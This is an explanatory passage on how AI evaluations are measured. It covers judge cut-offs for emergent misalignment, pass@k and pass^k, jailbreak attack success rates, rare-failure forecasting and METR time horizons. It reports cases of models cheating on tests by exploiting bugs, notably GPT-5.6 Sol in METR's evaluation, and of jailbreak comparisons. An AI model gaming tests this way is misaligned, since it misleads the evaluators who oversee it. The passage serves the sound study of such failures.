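A misalignment rate can depend heavily on whether an answer that scores exactly at the cut-off counts as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored answers from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.9% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.0% when a score of 30 also counted. The judge had given exactly 30 to about 15% of the coherent answers, presumably because it tended to give round scores.

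Using the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of its most probable score gave 32.7% under both rules, because a weighted average almost never lands exactly on 30. This is a practical reason to prefer the mean in an audit with a cut-off.

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge also raised the rates, from 3.7% to 8.0% for the aesthetic-preference model and from 3.2% to 5.2% for a second model, trained on harmless answers with a scatological theme. The aesthetic model had the higher rate under every combination of judge, boundary rule and scoring method that the researchers tried, but the gap ranged from 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough to be noise, to 5.7.

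*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blog post from June 2026, gives a more extreme example. Its author generated 400 answers from a publicly released model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, then had three judges score the answers under the 30/50 rule.

| Judge | Misaligned answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
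| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

The model's creators published a rate of about 21.5%. They scored different answers with an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the author could no longer access, so the difference between 21.5% and 9.85% could come from the answers, the judge or both. The differences within the table come almost entirely from the judges.

The exercise covered only one fine-tuned model and one set of answers. The author labeled 100 of the answers by hand, choosing many because the judges disagreed on them or because they scored near the cut-off. By these labels, GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged an answer but missed some misaligned ones, and Llama-3.1-8B missed far more. The author doesn't treat the labels as ground truth or claim to know which judge is correct. The author also says the result does not refute emergent misalignment, because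 the original study used controls and other benchmarks as well as this rate.

The table doesn't show whether the judges disagree about which answers are worse or only use the scale differently. In the second case, a higher cut-off for the lenient judges would bring the results closer together, but if the judges order the answers differently, no cut-off will make them flag the same ones. Publishing rates across a range of cut-offs, as the author proposes, would help show which is the case, especially if readers could also see the scores for each answer.

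### Does the ranking survive other cut-offs?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the cut-offs much more thoroughly. Their benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on thirteen datasets. It uses 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, with separate judging instructions for each. For every behavior they compare the fine-tuned model with the original:

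shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model's rate rises from 20% to 60%, for example, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Averaging the shifts over behaviors and datasets gives the score used to rank the models.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
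| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues then repeated the calculation with alignment cut-offs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, each combined with coherence cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70. Across the fifteen combinations, the Spearman correlation with the ranking under the usual rule averaged 0.984 and never fell below 0.976. With eight models, swapping two neighbors gives a correlation of 0.976. Only the four models in the middle, whose shifts lie between 0.197 and 0.236, ever swapped places.

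The sizes of the shifts were fairly stable too. For seven of the models, the standard deviation across the fifteen combinations was between 3% and 12% of the average. (The percentage means little for Qwen3.8-27B, whose shift is almost zero.)

This result is much more reassuring than the rescoring of the legal or financial models. The design probably explains much of the difference. Each figure averages over many items, behaviors and fine-tunes, so a few answers near a cut-off matter little. The scores are probability-weighted, which keeps them from clustering at exactly 30. The instructions also describe what a 0, a 50 and a 100 look like for each behavior, whereas the usual alignment scale describes only the ends.

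The two judges in EMERGE also ranked the models identically, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Each judge agreed less with the single human annotator (average kappa about 0.6), so the judges may share some errors. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so another training run might reorder the models in the middle even if changing the cut-off does not.

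The choice of questions affected some rankings more than the cut-offs did. Domingues and colleagues asked the same 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original research, with the same judges and cut-offs. The resulting rates ranked the eight original models much as EMERGE did (Spearman correlation 0.88). But when the researchers ranked the thirteen datasets by how much misalignment they caused, the two measures ordered 21% of the pairs differently. Part of this disagreement could arise because the eight-question rate describes only the fine-tuned model, while EMERGE subtracts what the original model already did.

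Subtracting the rate measured before fine-tuning matters a great deal for some behaviors. Before fine-tuning, 40% to 70% of answers to the deception items already counted as misaligned, depending on the model. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned versions could easily blame the new training data for behavior the models already showed.

### Sudden changes and sudden recoveries

Like exact match, a cut-off on alignment can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a model's alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, and training lowers the average from 40 to 35, 30, 25 and 20. The share of answers below 30 goes from 0.6% to 11%, 50%, 89% and 99%. Most of the change in this share happens in the middle two steps, although the average falls by the same amount each time. Real scores are more spread out, but the example shows why a plot of the share alone is weak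 evidence for a sudden switch in a model's character.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly misalignment appears and disappears, with this problem in mind. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on risky advice again, and applied the 30/50 rule at regular intervals. The misalignment rate rose sharply in the first phase, dropped after only 40 safe examples, and stayed low when the risky training resumed. A small amount of safe data seemed to have removed the misalignment and kept it from returning.

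The safe answers in the training data, however, were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and renewed training on risky advice could misalign the model again. Because the length difference was in the training data, an auditor could not have found it by changing the judge or the cut-off. When researchers compare two kinds of training data, the two should differ only in the property under study.

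Rao and colleagues studied a single base model, mostly with financial advice, though they saw similar patterns with medical advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment and say their results don't imply it is absent, but they conclude that earlier demonstrations may have overstated how robust it is. They found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, the jailbreak benchmark, because the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests had hardly changed. Emergent misalignment mostly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions, so an audit that sends only harmful requests could miss it.

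### Whether it happens at all

The two models that Gupta, Nutter and colleagues trained on harmless data had misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% with probability-weighted scores. Other researchers had reported 4.0% for a model trained on insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore poor evidence that the harmfulness of the training data mattered. Harmless but odd training data may weaken a model's safety training or damage its abilities, or the 30/50 rule may count some answers that aren't misaligned in the intended sense. As the researchers note, the rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

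Reading the flagged answers from harmless fine-tunes shows that some are a trained style used in the wrong context. A model trained on fiction may answer a beginner's question about diving safety with a sarcastic story, and a model trained to write database queries may answer a worried user with a query. Others are factual errors, such as a small model's assurance that it is safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. Such answers can be dangerous, but they don't show that narrow training has made a model broadly harmful. Telling the judge what the model was trained on and asking it to exclude such cases lowers the rate of flagged answers considerably, although a few answers on some topics still look like signs of a broadly harmful model.

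The better evidence for emergent misalignment comes from comparisons that keep the judge and the cut-off the same. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.23 for the models trained on harmful answers and −0.02 for the controls. Both were tested on the same items, so prompts that push any model toward bad answers can't explain the difference. Loss of ability doesn't seem to explain it either. The two groups' scores on ordinary ability tests differed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Yet the models trained on harmful answers shifted far more than the controls on behaviors scored against a reference answer, where a model that doesn't know the answer could be mistaken for one that is misbehaving.

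Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between a pair of tags. Under the 30/50 rule, with 400 answers per condition, the same model's results depended heavily on whether the test questions included that instruction.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
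|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

An audit that never included the instruction would have found almost nothing. A low rate on a fixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model does not have the problem. In EMERGE, models trained on insecure code also averaged 0% on the eight original questions, yet they showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

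The scoring could explain the individual rates in Saxena's results much more easily than the contrast between them. Another judge might cut the 22.8% to a few percent, as happened with the financial model. But a judge that was simply too strict or too lenient would affect both columns. To create the whole gap, its scores would have to depend on the tags themselves. Saxena also tested replacing the tags with a request to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck", and the misalignment rate was 17.5% with the request and close to zero without it.

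## Should repeated attempts be summarised by the average, the best or the worst?

A model can respond differently to the same request, so an auditor who makes several attempts has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. Three statistics are common, each averaged over tasks.

| Statistic | Value for one task | When it matters |
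|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt (pass@1) | *p* | A user tries once |
| At least one success in *k* attempts (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | Someone can retry and will recognize a success |
| Success on all *k* attempts (pass^k) | *p*ᵏ | The agent has to work every time |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, suits code generation because programmers can often run tests to find a working program among several. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, because an airline or a shop needs an agent that follows its policies with every customer. If "success" means getting a harmful answer, pass@k is an attacker's chance of getting one within *k* tries, and 1 minus pass@k is the model's chance of behaving well in all *k*.

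An auditor doesn't know *p*, but can estimate both statistics from *n* recorded runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The pass@*k* formula gives the share of these choices that contain at least one success, and the pass^*k* formula gives the share that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 10 runs, there are 210 ways to choose four runs. One choice contains only failures and 15 contain only successes, so pass@4 is 99.5% and pass^4 is 7.1%.

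Putting the observed rate of 0.6 straight into the table's formulas gives 97.4% and 13.0% instead. Milletarì and Kundu explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same recorded run several times. They also note that a task with no recorded successes gets an estimate of zero for every *k*, which doesn't show that the agent could never solve it.

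For graded answers, the counterpart of pass^k is the worst-of-k score. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) computes it from ten answers to each of 74 cases, by drawing *k* scores at random for each case, keeping the lowest and averaging over cases. If a model's four answers to a case score 9, 9, 8 and 3, the mean is 7.25, the worst of two is 5.7 on average, and the worst of four is 3. The score never rises as *k* grows, so readers need to know *k* to interpret it. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, also uses a worst-of-k score. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), performance on HealthBench drops by a third in the worst case.

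When answers are scored as right or wrong, worst-of-*k* and pass^*k* are the same. *CARM* (2026) cautions against interpreting either as robustness to attacks or to unfamiliar inputs. All *k* attempts use the same question, so they only show how much the model's answers to it vary.

### When more attempts reverse a ranking

Suppose agent P solves every task with probability 0.6, while agent Q always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

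| | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 60% | 97% | 13% |
| Agent Q | 50% | 50% | 50% |

P leads on the first two statistics and trails badly on the third. The earlier result about stochastic dominance applies here, with tasks in place of outputs and success probabilities in place of judge scores. All three statistics rise with *p*, so they can rank two agents in opposite orders only if the agents' curves cross. P's and Q's curves cross because P has more tasks with a success probability of at least 0.5, while Q has more with a probability of at least 0.9.

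The reversal requires success probabilities that differ between tasks. If each agent's probability were constant across tasks, the agent with the higher probability would lead on all three statistics. For a given average, spreading the probabilities out lowers pass@k and raises pass^k.

Safety rankings can also reverse when the summary changes from the average attempt to the worst. Suppose model A fails on 5% of attempts at every request, and model B always fails on one request in ten and never on the others. A looks safer on one attempt (5% against 10%). After twenty attempts at each request, A has failed at least once on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the requests, while B is still at 10%.

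But if each of the twenty attempts uses a different request chosen at random, the chance of at least one failure is 64% for A and 88% for B, so A is safer again. An auditor worried about a persistent attacker with one goal should repeat the same request, while one worried about many users who each ask something different should use the average.

### Agents that succeed sometimes but not every time

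*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench's shop tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

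Newer agents show similar gaps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked whether the agent had left the company's records in the correct state. The last column below gives the share of tasks that a model solved in all 20 recorded runs.

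| Model | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra are a real example of P and Q. GPT-5.4's success rate is 7 percentage points higher on a single attempt and 20 points higher when at least one attempt must succeed, but 20 points lower when all twenty must succeed. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt and 147 on none. Together these make up about three quarters of the tasks, compared with a third for GPT-5.4. Of all 18 models, Kimi-K3 solved the largest share of tasks at least once, but it solved fewer than one in seven every time.

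The choice of statistic can also reverse a trend. In version order, the three OpenAI models get steadily worse on one attempt, but the newest is by far the best on all twenty. The models may not be equivalent products, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's progress.

Li and colleagues' own figures for all twenty attempts are mostly higher, because they put each task's observed success rate into the *p*ᵏ formula. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes, which makes it hard to compare models on difficult tasks. Their method raises GPT-5.4 from 25.2% to 30.6% and GPT-6 Astra from 45.6% to 46.9%, without changing which of the two scores higher.

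The all-attempts figure is also very sensitive to faults in the test. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. If 1% of attempts crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, a perfect agent would score 99% on one attempt but only 82% on all twenty. The simulated customers also sometimes made things up. An automatic check flagged 10.4% of their follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5, although human reviewers often disagreed with such flags. Some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may therefore come from the simulated customers.

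The best and worst results can differ widely even over three attempts. *SWE Atlas* (2026) finds that coding agents' scores fall by a factor of two to three when all three attempts must succeed rather than at least one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54% on one group of 48 tasks when one success was enough and 31% when every attempt had to succeed. On another group of 18, it never succeeded, so the choice of statistic made no difference. Readers often can't check for such gaps because many studies report only one-attempt success, often from a single run, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out.

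An agent needs about a 97% chance of success on each attempt to have an even chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. That is well above the 50% or 80% that researchers use to define time horizons (the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate). The right *k*, the number of attempts that must all succeed, depends on how many times in a row the work has to go well.

The measured effect of training can also depend on the number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on this kind of business task. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. But the gain in the share of tasks solved at least once was no longer statistically significant at five attempts, and at twenty the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The estimates for the share solved on every attempt were higher after training. They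 conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. This seems right, although the original model already solved 89% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

Repeating tasks does not make up for having few of them. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks. The correct standard error for performance on new tasks was 0.073, almost three times as large.

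### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate is usually the share of an attacker's goals that are achieved, not the share of individual attacks that succeed. They treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, what resources the attacker has and how the auditor combines the attempts.

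They consider a comparison valid if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the measured rates are valid measurements of them. Using different numbers of attempts for different models often violates the first condition, like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Judges that make different errors on different models violate the second.

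Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared the best of many attempts with a single attempt. The paper reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The new method drew 392 responses to each request, using 49 settings for how the model chooses its words, and a scoring model picked the most promising response. The established method searched for an effective string of text to add, then drew one response per request. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

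Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings themselves mattered by drawing 49 responses per request under each setting from two Llama 2 models. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but gave a small chance of success on others that had almost none before. A 5% chance per response becomes a 92% chance of at least one success over 49 responses. Whether a setting makes the model more vulnerable therefore depends on how many times the attacker can try.

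In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues allowed about 50 attempts per request with a jailbreak but only one without. When Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined this comparison, they sent Llama 2 7B each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but many of the jailbreaks may be no better than asking repeatedly. Repeated asking also got answers from Llama 2 in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

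The 83% is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50.

Studies also differ in whether an attacker can use a different attack for each request. Suppose one jailbreak template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half. An attacker who can try both succeeds on every request, but the best single template succeeds on 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers had used the name "Top-1" for both kinds of success rate. A third difference is whether researchers test an attack on the requests they used to develop it or on new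 ones.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

After 1,000 independent requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce nearly 3,000 failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model would produce such a failure. This distinguishes a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if the model refuses both when each is asked once.

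They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that −log(−log *p*) for these queries should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. If we write *p* as 10⁻ᵐ, *m* should shrink by roughly the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a *p* of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase then cuts *m* by a third, so the forecast *p* for the riskiest query is about 0.2% in 10,000 queries, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million.

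Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries, not only the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time. An error of up to a factor of ten is large when estimating how often a behavior happens, but the forecast may still be good enough to warn a developer that the behavior is likely to appear at all.

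Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, because researchers can calculate it without generating many responses. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

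A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If the model answers each of *n* queries once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the average failure probability, so the average is still the right statistic for predicting how many failures will occur. But it is hard to estimate, because a few unusual queries can account for most of the expected failures, and a small test will probably miss them.

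The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries that the auditor tested. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would break this assumption, and so might ordinary users who find a new use for the model. Relying on only ten queries also makes a forecast sensitive to which ones happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate far beyond the range they checked.

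## How far does an agent's success rate depend on what counts as success?

To compute any statistic about repeated attempts, an auditor must first decide which attempts succeeded. For AI agents, auditors usually decide this by running automated tests on the finished work. An agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a bug in the tests, or by writing code that works but that no software project would accept. How the auditor counts these cases can change a result far more than sampling noise does.

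### From passes and failures to a time horizon

The nonprofit research group METR evaluates what AI agents can do on their own, and summarizes each agent's results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete with a stated probability. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

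METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to 30 hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR used a value from an expert instead. Each agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and every attempt gets a pass or a fail.

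METR next fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. For a task with human time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that turned a latent judgment into a rating between 0 and 1, and *h* and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit best. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

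80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR computes its confidence intervals by bootstrap, redrawing both tasks and attempts.

The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, is the task length at which its success rate, averaged over different tasks, is 50%. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. The horizon therefore indicates little about whether GPT-5 would succeed repeatedly on a given task, which is what pass^k measures.

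### Two horizons, two rankings

Suppose METR's method gives these results for two agents.

| | 50% horizon | Slope β | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 hours |
| Agent B | 9 hours | 1.0 | 2.25 hours |

A looks better to someone who can accept a 50% success rate, and B to someone who needs 80%. Both agents succeed 61% of the time on tasks of about 5.8 hours. A does better on longer tasks and B on shorter ones, so B has the longer horizon at any required success rate above 61%.

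This reversal can happen only when the agents' curves have different slopes. If METR fitted one slope for all agents, the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each, and the two rankings would always match. METR found that a shared slope generally predicts results on held-out tasks better than separate slopes do, and so did Nguyen and Fithian. Some differences between the 50% and 80% rankings of real agents therefore probably come from noise in the estimated slopes. One of the main researchers behind the original method also cautions, in a note for METR, that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because two numbers describe the whole curve. An agent that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

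An agent's 50% horizon can fall even when the agent does at least as well on every task, which can't happen with an average success rate. As an experiment, METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures could lower the long end of the curve.

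### Cheating in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same agent software. The model's 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

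| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A single task illustrates the order of these estimates. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, of which three pass honestly, four pass by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three of six) if the auditor discards the attempts that cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A second agent that never cheats and passes four times in ten scores 40% under every rule, so it ranks ahead of the first agent under the first rule and behind it under the other two.

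Counting cheating as failure estimates how often the agent delivers a legitimate solution when it behaves as it did in the test. This figure is relevant to a customer who wants the work done properly, but it can understate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task legitimately. Counting cheating as success estimates how often the agent passes the automated grading by any means.

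Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those attempts as on the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding removes attempts that would otherwise have failed, and the estimate comes out too high. METR also found that discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and no set of tasks under 30 hours could support a figure that high.

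METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgments are plausible but less independent than a measurement would have been. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, although METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result.

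How METR scored the runs affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models, but not the claim that it sometimes cheats. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released months earlier, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is effectively a tie given the intervals, and far higher otherwise.

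The success rate also depends on how well evaluators detect cheating, because undetected cheating always counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. If detection improves between two releases, the newer model can have a shorter horizon even if both models behave identically, just as switching judges between releases can change the results.

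Cheating can inflate ordinary success rates too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that the average pass rate of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when cheated passes were excluded. Cheating inflated individual models' pass rates as much as fivefold, so a ranking by pass rate partly reflects how readily each model cheated. Pass rates could also mislead someone testing a new instruction, because an instruction that stops a model from cheating may lower its pass rate even if the model solves as many tasks honestly as before, or more.

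### How much the analysis changes a horizon

Even when every run is labeled correctly, a model's time horizon depends on the statistical analysis. Alexander Barry examined how much in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note METR published in March 2026. METR had just fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and the fix shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore most affected by such choices.

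| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

**Curve shape.** METR tried nearly a dozen alternatives to the standard curve, including some that allow occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The two horizons usually moved in opposite directions because most alternatives were steeper than the standard curve.

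About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have encountered them during training. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it shortened Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate had gone from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate. If they are, the shorter horizon shows how much a few tasks can matter when a suite contains so few long ones, rather than correcting the original figure.

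The human times used to measure task length are noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, which lengthens the horizons of the most capable agents. METR estimated this effect by adding more noise to the recorded times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be roughly 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

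METR concluded that reasonable choices generally leave the results inside the published intervals. For Claude Opus 4.6, each change alone keeps the estimate inside the interval. Combining the private tasks with the noise adjustment gives between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve, and two of the four curves that Barry tried give estimates just below the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. Staying inside the interval is also easy because its upper limit is twelve times the lower one. Most of the changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours was probably too high as a best guess, even if the interval accurately reflected the uncertainty.

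For some older models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, fitting a different curve is enough to move the estimated horizon outside METR's 95% interval. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time. They found that tasks taking humans about 2 to 30 minutes were roughly equally difficult for the models, so the standard curve, which assumes a steady increase, fits poorly in that range. Their curve also predicts held-out results better.

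Nguyen and Fithian note that equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Among longer tasks, there might be another range where difficulty rises slowly or quickly, but nobody can know without building those tasks and testing models on them.

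### Does the upward trend survive?

A mistake that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate of time horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length or with the model's date can change the doubling time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several sources of error in the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test for one possible bias. If METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, the recorded times would understate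 the length of those tasks in particular.

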